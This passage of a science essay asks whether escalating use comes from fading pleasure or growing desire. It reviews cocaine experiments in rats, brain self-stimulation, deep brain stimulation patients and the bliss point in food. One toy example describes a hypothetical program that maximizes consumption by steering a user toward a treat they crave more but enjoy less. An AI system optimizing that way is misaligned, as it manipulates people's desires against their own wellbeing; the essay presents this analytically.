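This choice could reflect either escalation in strength or curiosity, because the less common tapes were both more extreme and less familiar. Zillmann and Bryant recorded what people watched, which is closer to wanting than to liking. A test could separate the two explanations by offering milder tapes that were just as unfamiliar and asking people how much they enjoyed them. If those tapes were just as popular, the volunteers would have been looking for something new, and a wider selection of mild material would have satisfied them.

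## Drug experiments on whether falling pleasure or rising desire drives escalation

Rats that can get cocaine for six hours a day take more of it as the weeks pass, even though the dose stays the same and the experimenter adds nothing new. This makes drugs a clearer case of escalation than snacks or videotapes. Researchers have argued for three decades about whether the rats take more because they enjoy the drug less or because they want it more.

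Until 1998, experimenters usually gave rats access to cocaine for three hours a day or less, because intake then stayed steady and was easy to compare from day to day. That year, Serge Ahmed and George Koob gave 12 rats access for one hour a day and another 12 for six hours. Pressing a lever delivered a fixed dose into a vein, so the rats could increase their intake only by taking doses more often. The one-hour rats' intake held steady. From the fifth session on, the six-hour rats took significantly more than in the first, and their intake kept rising over 22 sessions. Koob reports similar increases with heroin, methamphetamine and nicotine, and with alcohol once experimenters had made the rats dependent on it.

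Tolerance doesn't explain the escalation well. If the rats had only become less sensitive to cocaine, a larger dose should affect them as a smaller one used to, which would shift the curve relating dose to intake sideways. Instead, the curve moved up. After escalating, the six-hour rats took almost twice as much cocaine as the one-hour rats at every dose tested. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, a review, concludes that neither tolerance nor sensitization to the drug can simply explain this kind of shift.

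### Thresholds that rise before intake does

Ahmed, Koob and colleagues proposed that the rats' baseline had dropped. In 2002 they tested this by also letting rats work for electrical brain stimulation, and measuring the reward threshold 3 hours after each cocaine session and again at 17 to 22 hours. The threshold rose from session to session in the six-hour rats but not in the one-hour rats or in rats that got no cocaine. In the six-hour rats, it hadn't returned to normal before the next session. The rise came before the increase in cocaine intake and correlated strongly with it. In other experiments with heroin, methamphetamine and nicotine, thresholds and intake also rose together.

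The rising thresholds fit the first half of Koob's allostatic account, a weakened reward system. The second half is that overactive stress circuits leave the user seeking relief. The evidence for this comes mostly from drugs that block CRF, a chemical the brain releases under stress. These drugs reversed the rise in thresholds that follows withdrawal from nicotine or alcohol. They also reduced drinking in alcohol-dependent rats but not in nondependent rats, as expected if only the dependent rats were drinking for relief. The cocaine results fit less well, because one CRF blocker reduced intake in both the one-hour and the six-hour rats. Robinson and Berridge add that CRF isn't purely a distress signal. Stimulating it in certain brain regions makes rats work harder for food or drugs, and the same rats seek out the stimulation.

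The order of events is the strongest evidence in the threshold data, but it doesn't settle the cause. Six-hour rats get more cocaine than one-hour rats from the first day because they have longer to press. That extra cocaine could raise the threshold within days and also strengthen desire for the drug more slowly, without the first change causing the second. The threshold also measures what a rat will work for rather than how much it enjoys the reward, and nobody in these experiments filmed the rats' faces to see whether sugar still pleased them.

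### Desire that outlasts withdrawal

Robinson and Berridge argued in their rival theory, proposed in 1993, that repeated drug use sensitizes the brain's dopamine system in vulnerable people, so it reacts more strongly to the drug and especially to cues that predict it. Since they hold that dopamine produces wanting and not liking, a sensitized user wants the drug more without enjoying it more. The sensitization is lasting, but the wanting comes in bursts when the user meets a cue, and the surroundings affect how strong those bursts are. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving until near the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to smoke.

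Robinson and Berridge never claimed that liking has to fall. A figure in their 1993 paper showed it declining moderately, and they now partly blame that figure for the misunderstanding, but they wrote in the text that there was little objective evidence that drugs become less euphoric. Clinicians often infer a loss of pleasure when users raise their doses, but Robinson and Berridge point out that users might also do this because they have grown tolerant to the unpleasant or disabling effects. Someone who no longer feels sick after three drinks can have a fourth, even if the first three are as enjoyable as ever.

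Their main objection to Koob is that people often relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over. If people took drugs mainly to escape distress, ending the distress should end the addiction. Cocaine is even harder for Koob's view to explain because its withdrawal is fairly weak. One study they cite found that symptoms after high doses were modest and short-lived, with no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days.

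Koob hypothesizes that a lasting drop in baseline explains relapse long after withdrawal. Reward thresholds haven't stayed raised long enough to show this, but an effect in alcohol experiments lasted somewhat longer. Rats made dependent through exposure to alcohol vapour were still drinking more two weeks after acute withdrawal, and CRF blockers reduced that drinking too. Koob (2015), in *The dark side of emotion*, also separates a craving for reward, which drug cues set off, from a craving for relief, which stress sets off. The craving for relief would explain why a stressful week can end a long abstinence. But two weeks is much shorter than the years that some people abstain before relapsing, and Robinson and Berridge note that even happy events, such as a promotion or a lottery win, reportedly lead some people to relapse.

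Koob objected in 2015 that neurobiological and clinical studies had produced little evidence that addiction progresses through sensitized wanting, and that there was little independent evidence that wanting and liking are separate. The second objection seems too strong. The dopamine-depleted rats still enjoyed sugar, and Robinson and Berridge cite human studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them.

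Critics had better evidence for the first complaint. Sensitized animals should run around more on cocaine and release more dopamine, but rats with long daily access did neither. Robinson and Berridge answer that the experimenters tested too early, because heavy use also produces tolerance, which hides the sensitization for days or weeks after the last dose. Rats tested 30 days after long access ended showed both signs.

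This answer explains relapse better than escalation. If tolerance hides sensitization while a rat uses the drug heavily every day, it is hard to see how sensitization could make the rat take more. For Robinson and Berridge's theory to explain escalation, the rat's desire for the drug would have to grow during those weeks even though its running doesn't.

They also argue that six hours a day of continuous access is a poor model of human use, because people tend to binge, stop and binge again. Rats given cocaine in short bouts with pauses between them develop stronger sensitization and more addiction-like behaviour than rats with either short or long continuous access. So the amount of drug may matter less than how suddenly and how often its level in the brain spikes.

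A nicotine experiment that Koob describes shows how hard it is to tell the theories apart. Rats with 21 hours of access increased their intake when they had a day or two off between sessions, but not when they had nicotine daily. Those with two-day breaks also worked harder for it. This pattern could reflect sensitization from intermittent use or the withdrawal that sets in during breaks. A CRF blocker stopped the increase, which favours Koob's theory.

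### What rats do before the lever appears

Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, looked directly for growing desire. They followed 37 genetically varied rats through 30 sessions over eight weeks, including 10 two-hour sessions and then 15 six-hour ones. For the first 15 minutes in the chamber, the levers were out of reach while cameras tracked how far each rat moved and how often it put its nose where the cocaine lever would appear. The researchers divided the number of these nose visits by the distance travelled, so that rats wouldn't score highly just because they were restless.

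To measure tolerance and sensitization, the researchers gave each rat a standard injection of cocaine before the experiment, after the short sessions and after the long ones, and recorded how far it ran. On average, the distance they ran did not change, but 14 rats ran further after the last injection than after the first, and 22 ran less far. The two groups took about the same amount of cocaine throughout.

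Seeking before the session predicted intake much better. The researchers scored each rat's seeking by its movement and its visits to the lever area near the end of the two-hour phase. The table gives the correlation between that score and the rat's total cocaine intake in each phase.

| Phase | Correlation with intake |
|---|---|
| Two-hour sessions | 0.65 |
| Six-hour sessions 1–5 | 0.61 |
| Six-hour sessions 6–10 | 0.59 |
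| Six-hour sessions 11–14 | 0.17 |

The link disappeared in the third week because the rats that had shown little interest caught up, visiting the lever area as often as the others and taking about as much cocaine. Robinson and Berridge's theory requires this growth in desire during heavy use, and it occurred while the rats' running showed no overall sensitization.

The title nevertheless claims more than the experiment can support. Ramborger and colleagues measured tolerance by locomotion and did not measure reward thresholds or any hedonic reaction. A rat might run as far on cocaine as it did two months earlier but enjoy it half as much, or run less and enjoy it just as much, so their data rule out very little about falling pleasure. Sorting rats by whether a score rose or fell will also produce two diverging groups even if the changes are mostly noise, and groups formed from noise wouldn't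 predict anything.

The measure of desire also has problems. A rat that stays near the lever may be drawn to it, but it may also be miserable and waiting for relief, or acting out of habit. Ramborger and colleagues discuss both alternatives. During the six-hour phase, seeking was strongest after a weekend without cocaine, which again is consistent with both theories. If visits to the lever area measured motivation in general, they should predict how many times a rat will press for one more dose. The correlation was weak after the short sessions (0.33) and close to zero after the long ones (0.05).

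The fact that seeking predicts intake also doesn't show that seeking drives it. Rats that took more cocaine early on had more chances to learn what the lever did, so heavy use could have produced the seeking. Every rat also went through the same sequence, and no group stayed on two-hour sessions for the whole eight weeks. The safest conclusion is that interest in the lever is an early sign of which rats will escalate first.

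### People who want more than they enjoy

People, unlike rats, can report how much they enjoy a drug. Robinson and Berridge cite a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people drink more because drinking has stopped being fun. It conflicts less with Koob's full account, since a person whose ordinary mood has sunk could still enjoy a drink, partly as an escape from that mood. Asking people how much they like alcohol doesn't show how they feel on the days they don't drink.

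Most people who try a drug do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of heroin users do, and many people who misuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties. Their theory is meant to explain only the minority who keep relapsing despite sincerely wanting to quit. Others may well take drugs for pleasure, for company or to feel less bad.

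The theory also began with cocaine and amphetamine, and several researchers doubt that it extends to heroin. In one brain-imaging study, 50 mg of heroin gave people addicted to it a euphoric high, but the scans showed no dopamine release. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the participants were long-term users on methadone, a substitute opioid, and had taken their last dose only 24 hours earlier, when tolerance would hide any sensitized response. In people who had used opioids without becoming dependent, morphine changed the scanner's signal by 8–9%. The method is insensitive, so a change of 10% corresponds to roughly a fivefold rise in dopamine. They admit that the literature on this is thin and contradictory. A high without detectable dopamine release is a problem for their theory of wanting,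 but a bigger problem for the view that dopamine is pleasure itself.

Parkinson's patients offer a different kind of evidence, because doctors raise their dopamine activity for reasons unrelated to addiction. Without medication, these patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop compulsive habits. On drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, according to one source that Robinson and Berridge cite. That figure is an upper limit, so the usual rate is presumably lower. Some patients begin to gamble, shop or binge on food compulsively, and others become preoccupied with sex or pornography.

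Some patients also crave the medication itself, usually L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. They take far more than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to get it. Studies found that the craving can continue, or even intensify, just after a dose, although doctors had first assumed that these patients were trying to escape the discomfort of a dose wearing off. The patients don't report liking L-dopa more than other patients do. In a scanning study, those who released more dopamine in response to the drug reported more compulsive wanting but not more liking.

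These cases are the strongest human evidence that desire can rise by itself. When someone who never cared for slot machines starts gambling after a change of prescription, years of fading pleasure are unlikely to be the cause. However, the liking ratings cover only L-dopa, so patients might still enjoy gambling more than before. Parkinson's disease also damages the dopamine system, so the same drugs might affect a healthy brain differently. Finally, a pill that acts directly on dopamine receptors shows what a sensitized system could do to someone, but it doesn't show that songs or sweets can sensitize that system.

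### If wanting is the engine

Whether someone trying to maximize pleasure has a reason to escalate depends on which theory is right. If use rises because pleasure has fallen, a larger dose makes up some of the loss. If use rises because wanting has grown while pleasure stays the same, there is no loss to make up. That person might still choose a large dose because it is more enjoyable, but wouldn't need to keep raising it. Escalation would benefit someone trying to maximize consumption under either theory.

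A toy example with made-up numbers shows how maximizing liking can diverge from maximizing consumption. Suppose a program can offer one of two treats. The first gives a liking of 6 every time, and the user's wanting for it stays at 6. The second gives a liking of 5 every time, but wanting for it starts at 5 and grows by 10% with each use. A program that maximizes liking always offers the first treat. A program that maximizes consumption also starts with the first, but if it tries the second treat twice, wanting for it reaches 6.05 and the program switches permanently. After ten uses, wanting has reached 13 while liking is still 5. The user now gets less pleasure than from the first treat and pursues it more than twice as hard, although neither treat has become less enjoyable.

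Breaks help when satiation is the problem, but with cocaine, desire seems to grow during breaks, and in the nicotine experiment only the rats that had days off escalated. Spacing out doses to keep a drug pleasant could therefore make the user want it more between doses. It is much less clear whether the same holds for ordinary pleasures. In Epstein's snack experiment, the obese women who came to work harder for a snack had been eating it every day.

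## Electrical stimulation of the reward system in animals and patients

Rats that can send a small electric current into their own brains often do so at the same rate for months without needing a stronger current, unlike rats with long daily access to cocaine. If the current gives them pleasure, this is the clearest exception to the idea that every pleasure fades with repetition.

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident in Montreal in the early 1950s. They meant to put electrodes in a rat's midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery. According to *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, his first electrode ended up well forward of its target. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. It died before they finished testing it, and they couldn't recover its brain, so their only evidence of where the electrode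 had gone was an X-ray.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes the method that followed. A rat steps on a pedal and receives a current for up to half a second, then has to let go and press again for more. The pedal stood in front of the only opening the rats could look out of, so even when it did nothing they pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a well-placed electrode, they learned within a minute or two to press once or twice a second. Rates around 5,000 an hour were common when the electrode was in the rear part of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that helps regulate hunger, thirst and body temperature.

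### Rats that keep pressing

Olds wanted to know whether the rats would ever have enough. When he gave them an hour a day, they usually pressed at the same rate throughout the hour, for as many days or months as he tested them. When he left the current available for a day or two, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

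Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Tiredness can't explain this, since rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed far more. So whether brain stimulation satiates depends on where the electrode is.

Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat unlimited access to brain stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 presses in total. The experimenters ended the test, and the daily record gave no sign that the rat would have stopped. A single rat can't show how common this is, but the result does count against a claim about every reward.

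A steady rate of pressing is weaker evidence of a steady effect than it seems, though. Olds got his stable rates with currents well above the level at which rats start to press. At that strength, extra current often adds few presses, so a rat could become much less sensitive to the stimulation without pressing more slowly.

Results from one of Olds's rats partly answer this objection. Its electrode was in or near the diagonal band, a narrow strip of the forebrain. The rat pressed at its full rate as soon as the current reached 10 microamperes, and no faster at 150. Olds measured the same pattern every day for eight months. A rat that had become much less sensitive would have needed more than 10 microamperes to start pressing. The cocaine experiments support the same conclusion, since reward thresholds didn't rise in the rats that got brain stimulation but no cocaine.

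Unlike the rats described above, those in Stein and Ray's (1959) *Self-Regulation of Brain-Stimulating Current Intensity in the Rat* could control the strength of the current. Each press on either of two levers delivered a brief burst of current, but one lever also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. In the records of two rats, one kept the current within a narrow range for six hours and the other for four, although a rat whose pleasure was fading could have kept raising it.

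This is the most direct evidence against escalation in strength, but it covers hours, not weeks. The rats may also have settled for less than the most rewarding current because anything stronger hurt or frightened them. Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* points out that the current at many sites excites both neurons that make it rewarding and separate neurons that make it unpleasant.

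### Why the current doesn't satiate

Some rats prefer the current to food. Shizgal cites a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, and a later one, in which rats gave up their only chance to eat that day to work for stimulation of the hypothalamus. In another experiment, rats that had gone without water for a long time still preferred the current to a drink. Valenstein and Beer's rat must have stopped to eat and drink, or it wouldn't have lasted 20 days. Rats with unlimited time can eat between bouts of pressing, but Routtenberg and Lindy's had to choose between food and the current.

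Shizgal and Kent Conover tested whether the bodily signals that make food satiating also affect how much rats value the current. They let a large amount of sugar solution build up in rats' guts. The rats then valued sugar much less, and some avoided it, but the current kept all or most of its value. In a companion experiment, they depleted rats of sodium, which made salty water far more attractive but didn't change the value of the current.

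However, rats chose sugar over a weak current and a strong current over sugar, and five out of six preferred sugar and current together to the current alone. Shizgal concludes that the brain converts both into a common measure of value. Signals from the body adjust the value of food before that conversion, and the electrode acts after it. The current therefore gives the rat the value of a reward without the signals that would normally reduce that value.

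Shizgal also suggests that the rat learns from the current that something valuable has arrived, but not what it is. This could be another reason rats don't tire of it. Sensory-specific satiety depends on particular qualities of a food, even the colour of a chocolate, so it would not develop for a reward with no recognizable qualities.

But at some electrode sites, the body's signals still affect how an animal responds to the current. At one of Olds's sites, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full, although only at 10 microamperes and not at stronger currents. A castrated rat with an electrode in another region responded to 15 microamperes when it had plenty of testosterone, but ignored even 55 when it had little. Shizgal's explanation therefore probably applies only to some electrodes.

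It also leaves out other reasons pleasures fade, such as a rising standard of comparison. If the rats' standard had risen to match the stimulation, they should have lost interest. Perhaps no such standard applies to electrical stimulation. Or perhaps the pleasure did fade, and the rats kept pressing for some other reason.

### Do the rats enjoy it?

Newspapers announced the discovery of a "pleasure area" in the brain in 1954. Animals will starve for stimulation there, which seems to show that they enjoy it, but Shizgal thinks that pressing for it doesn't prove pleasure, because much of what controls people's actions operates outside awareness, and the signal that keeps a rat pressing might too. He still expects strong signals to reach awareness as pleasure at least some of the time, and notes that some patients have described stimulation of comparable regions as pleasant.

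Taste reactivity offers a partial test. At many sites in the hypothalamus, the current that rats work for also makes them eat. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, who had run the 20-day experiment, tested whether the current makes rats eat by making food taste better. The rats ate more, but their faces and tongues showed no more liking for sugar than before, and if anything slightly more dislike. At these sites, the current seems to make rats want food more without making them like it more. The experiment doesn't show how the current itself feels, since rats have no known facial expression for that.

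Patients can describe how the stimulation feels, but the most famous descriptions are hard to interpret. From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients in New Orleans and gave some of them buttons to stimulate themselves. In 1972, the best known of these patients, a young man Heath called B-19, took part in an experiment meant to change his sexual orientation. He pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 intense pleasure.

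Berridge later reread the case, partly with the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach, and came to doubt this. The reports describe sexual arousal and a strong desire to press again, but they don't quote B-19 exclaiming at how good it felt, and the stimulation didn't bring him to orgasm. Another of Heath's patients described something that sounds more like wanting than liking. He said that his button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm he could never reach, and that he sometimes pressed it frantically trying to get there.

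The rereading relies heavily on what the reports leave out. Heath's team did write that B-19 felt euphoric, and the lack of a supporting quotation isn't evidence that he felt no pleasure. But Heath was looking for a pleasure centre, and his patients had good reason to tell him what he hoped to hear. The cases are good evidence that stimulation can produce intense wanting, but much weaker evidence that the pleasure was intense or lasting.

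### When pressing becomes compulsive

An electrode excites whatever neurons lie near its tip. With optogenetics, researchers add a light-sensitive protein to one type of neuron and use light to switch on only those neurons. In 2018, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues used this method to let mice activate their own dopamine neurons by pressing a lever. The mice pressed it readily, but only some continued when they had to endure electric shocks to get the stimulation.

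The mice that persevered had developed a lastingly stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps weigh options, to the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions. When the researchers strengthened that connection in mice that had given up, they became compulsive too. Weakening it in the mice that persevered made them less compulsive.

Even direct activation of dopamine neurons doesn't automatically make animals persist despite harm. Something else has to change, and it does so in only some animals. Pascoli and colleagues measured how much the mice pressed, not how much they liked the stimulation, so the mice that carried on may not have enjoyed it any more than the mice that stopped.

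Olds had done a cruder version of this test, in which rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next few bursts of brain stimulation. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. But the well-fed rats stopped once the shocks became strong enough.

Rats can also lose interest quickly. Shizgal describes one that had learned to sprint down an alley for stimulation at the far end. When the experimenter switched it off, the rat gave up within a few trials, lay down and yawned. This doesn't look like the after-effect that Solomon and Corbit would predict for an intense pleasure repeated many times. A rat that had just lost the current after 20 days of continuous access would be a better test of their prediction.

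### Two patients who wanted more

Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported the closest human parallel to these rats in 1986. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells the case. Doctors had placed an electrode in a middle-aged woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain and given her a device to control it. She found the stimulation was also erotic, especially when she turned it up almost to full power and pressed the button repeatedly. Over the next two years she spent whole days stimulating herself. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. The stimulation also set off irregular heartbeats several times.

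Portenoy's report adds that she tampered with the device to increase the current, and that she sometimes begged her family to limit her access to it but soon demanded it back. Like Heath's patients, she was aroused but did not reach orgasm. She clearly persisted despite harm, and the tampering suggests that she escalated the strength of the stimulation. It's less clear that fading pleasure caused this escalation. She may have needed more current as its effect on her pain wore off, or each burst may have left her wanting another.

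The second patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had helped. When he came in for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
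| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal and would make the battery last longer. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he wanted to be a little happier in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, arguing that people need room for natural ups and downs and should be able to feel good events as good. This resembles Pearce's reason for rejecting uniform bliss. The patient accepted the decision but after a while stopped coming for check-ups, and Nautilus does not report what happened to him.

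He had reason to ask for more even if the effect of 3 volts hadn't faded, because he had felt perfectly happy at 4 volts the day before and was now living at 3. He also made the request after one day and said he felt fine, so it may not have been the start of escalation. His anxiety rose at 5 volts, which suggests an upper limit. Someone maximizing his liking at that moment would have chosen about 4 volts and stopped there, much as Stein and Ray's rats kept to a preferred current. It is unknown whether 4 volts would still have made him happy a month later.

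In another case, the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a woman who suddenly felt very happy, although stimulation hadn't improved her compulsions. She begged him to leave the settings alone. He switched the device off, saying that his job was to treat her complaints and not to make her happy.

### Whether settings rise in depression trials

More patients have received long-term stimulation to treat depression than to produce happiness. In the depression trials, surgeons implant electrodes in people whom drugs, psychotherapy and usually electroconvulsive therapy have not helped. A pulse generator under the skin then delivers current continuously, and doctors control the settings.

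Coenen, Bewernick and colleagues (2019), in *Superolateral medial forebrain bundle deep brain stimulation in major depression*, treated 16 people by stimulating part of the medial forebrain bundle. This tract connects the dopamine neurons of the midbrain with the forebrain and runs through the area of the hypothalamus that rats eagerly press a lever to stimulate. The patients' average score on a standard depression scale, where higher is worse, fell from 29.6 before surgery to an average of 12.9 over the following year. Ten patients improved substantially within a week, and half of all the patients were in remission after a year.

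The current averaged 2.1 milliamperes at first and 3.0 over the whole year. The increase could be a sign of tolerance, but Coenen and colleagues don't describe it that way. Doctors usually start low and raise the current until it works or causes side effects, which in this trial were mostly blurred or double vision. The two averages don't show whether the current rose all year or only in the first weeks.

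A smaller trial had a clearer rule for adjusting stimulation. In *A longitudinal study on deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle*, Fenoy, Schulz and colleagues (2018) followed six patients and changed the settings only if someone got worse or failed to respond for at least two weeks. One patient dropped out. After a year, four of the other five had depression scores more than 70% below their starting level. Two of those four had needed their settings increased during weeks when family troubles brought their symptoms back. These setbacks were temporary and had an obvious trigger, which doesn't look like a steady loss of effect. But a treatment that was slowly wearing off might also fail first in a stressful week, so results from five patients can't rule out tolerance.

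The benefit can last much longer than a year. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* (Unadkat, Quevedo and colleagues, 2024) reviews trials at several brain sites. In one small group, five of eight patients were still doing well 11 years after surgery, with depression scores 63% below their starting level. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* (Khosravi, 2025) puts the long-term response rate at 48% and finds that most of the improvement comes in the first year and then levels off. Average stimulation settings didn't differ significantly between patients who responded and those who didn't. Neurologists who stimulate the thalamus to treat tremor have reported that the benefit wears off in some patients, so tolerance to stimulation is possible. The depression studies give little sign of it, but they report settings in much less detail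 than symptoms.

It is also uncertain how much of the relief comes from the current. The table shows the results of trials that compared real stimulation with sham stimulation, in which patients have the electrodes but receive no current.

| Site | Patients | Real against sham stimulation | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcallosal cingulate | 90 | 20% against 12% responded (not significant) | 49% responded at two years |
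| Ventral capsule and striatum | 30 | No significant difference | 23% responded at two years |
| Internal capsule and nucleus accumbens | 25 | Less depression with real stimulation | 44% responded after more than four years |
| Medial forebrain bundle | 16 | No clear difference at eight weeks | 50% in remission at one year |

The trial in the third row adjusted each patient's settings for a year before the comparison. The others made the comparison before the settings were right, so they may have failed because of timing more than because of the treatment. Inserting the electrodes may itself relieve depression temporarily. In Fenoy's trial, depression scores fell by 28% before anyone switched on the current.

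Stopping the stimulation provides better evidence. Some of Coenen's patients immediately got worse when their stimulator batteries ran down without anyone noticing. Unadkat and colleagues describe a trial that dropped its planned break in stimulation after the first three patients relapsed, and another in which three of five patients relapsed during sham stimulation.

A relapse alone wouldn't prove that the current was still helping, because in the subtraction model even a fully adapted person feels worse when the dose stops. But these patients felt much better with the current than before surgery, so they hadn't fully adapted. Unadkat and colleagues also describe the relapses in the first of these trials as a return of the symptoms patients had before surgery. A strong opponent process would have made them feel worse than they did before surgery.

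### Relief without euphoria

Helen Mayberg, the neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, doesn't think it makes people happy. When her team first switched on the current in the subcallosal cingulate in 2003, the patient suddenly felt calm and compared it to noticing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when they turned the current off. The lasting improvement in such patients came gradually over months, without euphoria. Mayberg says that she brings patients from minus 10 to 0 and that the rest is up to them. One woman with a history of alcohol problems went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that they wouldn't.

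Mayberg is much more wary of stimulating the reward system itself. She predicts that doctors who try it "will wind up with people who demand more and more current". Thomas Schläpfer, who led the medial forebrain bundle trial with Coenen, replied that his team had never seen hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, in patients stimulated there. He said the worst effect of too much current was a tingling like that from too much coffee.

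The published trial mostly supports his claim. The team saw no euphoria during surgery or while adjusting the settings, but one of the 16 patients became hypomanic for three days after a change of settings, until doctors reprogrammed the device. In Fenoy's trial, average scores on a mania scale were 1.8 before surgery and 0.8 a year later. During surgery, both teams saw more eye contact, friendlier conversation and more energy, which they call appetitive motivation. If stimulating that bundle feels like this, rats might press for it because it makes them eager, without feeling blissful.

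But these trials can't refute Mayberg's prediction, because the patients couldn't turn up their own current, as Portenoy's patient did. Doctors also treat euphoria as a side effect and typically remove it, which prevents a trial from showing whether it would have faded. According to Unadkat and colleagues, hypomania and mania are among the most common side effects of stimulating the ventral capsule and striatum, and doctors typically respond by lowering the voltage.

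Lasting relief from depression is therefore poor evidence that euphoria would last. A person whose depression has lifted can still enjoy some things more than others and still get used to a new car. The current may hold back a harmful process, as Mayberg believes, in which case there may be no extra pleasure for patients to adapt to. To find out whether euphoria lasts, someone would have to keep a patient at a setting like Synofzik's 4 volts for months and ask for the same ratings every day, which none of these studies did.

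## Feeding trials and the dispute over food addiction

Nobody has kept a patient at peak happiness for months, but food companies have spent decades making food that millions of people enjoy every day. If maximizing liking leads to escalation, recipes should have become steadily stronger, or people should need larger portions to get the same pleasure.

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed around 1950 that an artificial object can attract an animal more than its natural counterpart does. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant egg instead of their own. Tinbergen called such objects supernormal stimuli because they exaggerate the features an animal responds to.

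Ice cream might be a supernormal food, since it combines more sugar and fat than almost anything people could find in the wild. But people are born liking sweetness and learn to like most other flavours, whereas gull chicks peck at a bill soon after hatching. Tinbergen measured pecking and sitting, which are closer to wanting than to liking. He compared how strongly birds responded to different objects, so his experiments don't show whether a chick raised with the red rod would eventually need a redder one.

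### The bliss point

Most people like a drink more as sugar is added, up to a certain concentration, and less beyond it. Food researchers call that concentration the bliss point. For sugar in water it is often around 10%, about the same as in ordinary cola, although some people go on liking sweeter solutions and others dislike even mild ones.

A company that maximizes liking should therefore stop adding sugar at some point, and may even be able to remove some. In *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013), the journalist Michael Moss describes how the market researcher Howard Moskowitz tested 61 recipes for a new flavour of Dr Pepper in nearly 4,000 tastings. Liking had a broad peak, so the company could use 1.69 millilitres of flavouring instead of 2 and please people just as much.

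The bliss point prevents escalation in sweetness only if it stays fixed. If eating sweet food every day raised it, companies would have to keep adding sugar, just as the dose keeps rising in the subtraction model.

A six-month Dutch trial, reported in 2025 by Eva Čad, Kees de Graaf and colleagues, tested whether eating more or less sweet food changes how much people like sweetness. The team supplied about half the diet of 180 adults. Some got mostly sweet foods such as jam and chocolate, others got mostly foods that weren't sweet, such as ham and cheese, and the rest got a mixture. The amount of sweet food people ate didn't change how much they liked sweetness. After the trial, participants went back to eating about as much sweet food as before.

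In 2016, Paul Wise and colleagues reported that people who cut much of the sugar from their diets for three months began to find puddings sweeter, but not more or less pleasant. This suggests that pleasure does not always adapt when sensation does.

Salt behaves differently. In the 1980s, Mary Bertino, Gary Beauchamp and colleagues found that people who spent several months on a low-sodium diet came to prefer less salty food. People who added extra salt to their food came to prefer more, but people who swallowed extra salt in tablets did not, so the change seems to depend on tasting the salt. These changes look like Helson's shifting standard, and they show that the standard can fall as well as rise.

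The best evidence on rich food comes from an experiment that Sharmili Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues reported in 2023. For eight weeks, people of normal weight ate a small daily snack on top of their usual diet. Those whose snack was high in fat and sugar came to like low-fat food less, and their brains responded more strongly to food, although they gained no more weight than people who ate a lighter snack. A richer diet therefore seems to make plain food less appealing. But tolerance would more likely have weakened the brain response than strengthened it, and the experiment didn't test whether people came to want even richer food.

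Liking for a particular food can still fade, as it did in Epstein's snack experiment, but someone tired of one biscuit can switch to another that is equally sweet.

### What has increased

If recipes have a natural ceiling, another kind of escalation is still possible as more products move towards it. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction* reports that the share of energy-dense foods, those with more than 2 calories per gram, rose from about 37% in the late 1980s to 47% in 2018.

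In 2019, the psychologist Tera Fazzino and colleagues proposed a definition that lets researchers count foods designed to be hard to stop eating. They call a food hyperpalatable if it passes both thresholds in any row of this table.

| Combination | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat | At least 0.30% sodium by weight |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar |
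| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate | At least 0.20% sodium by weight |

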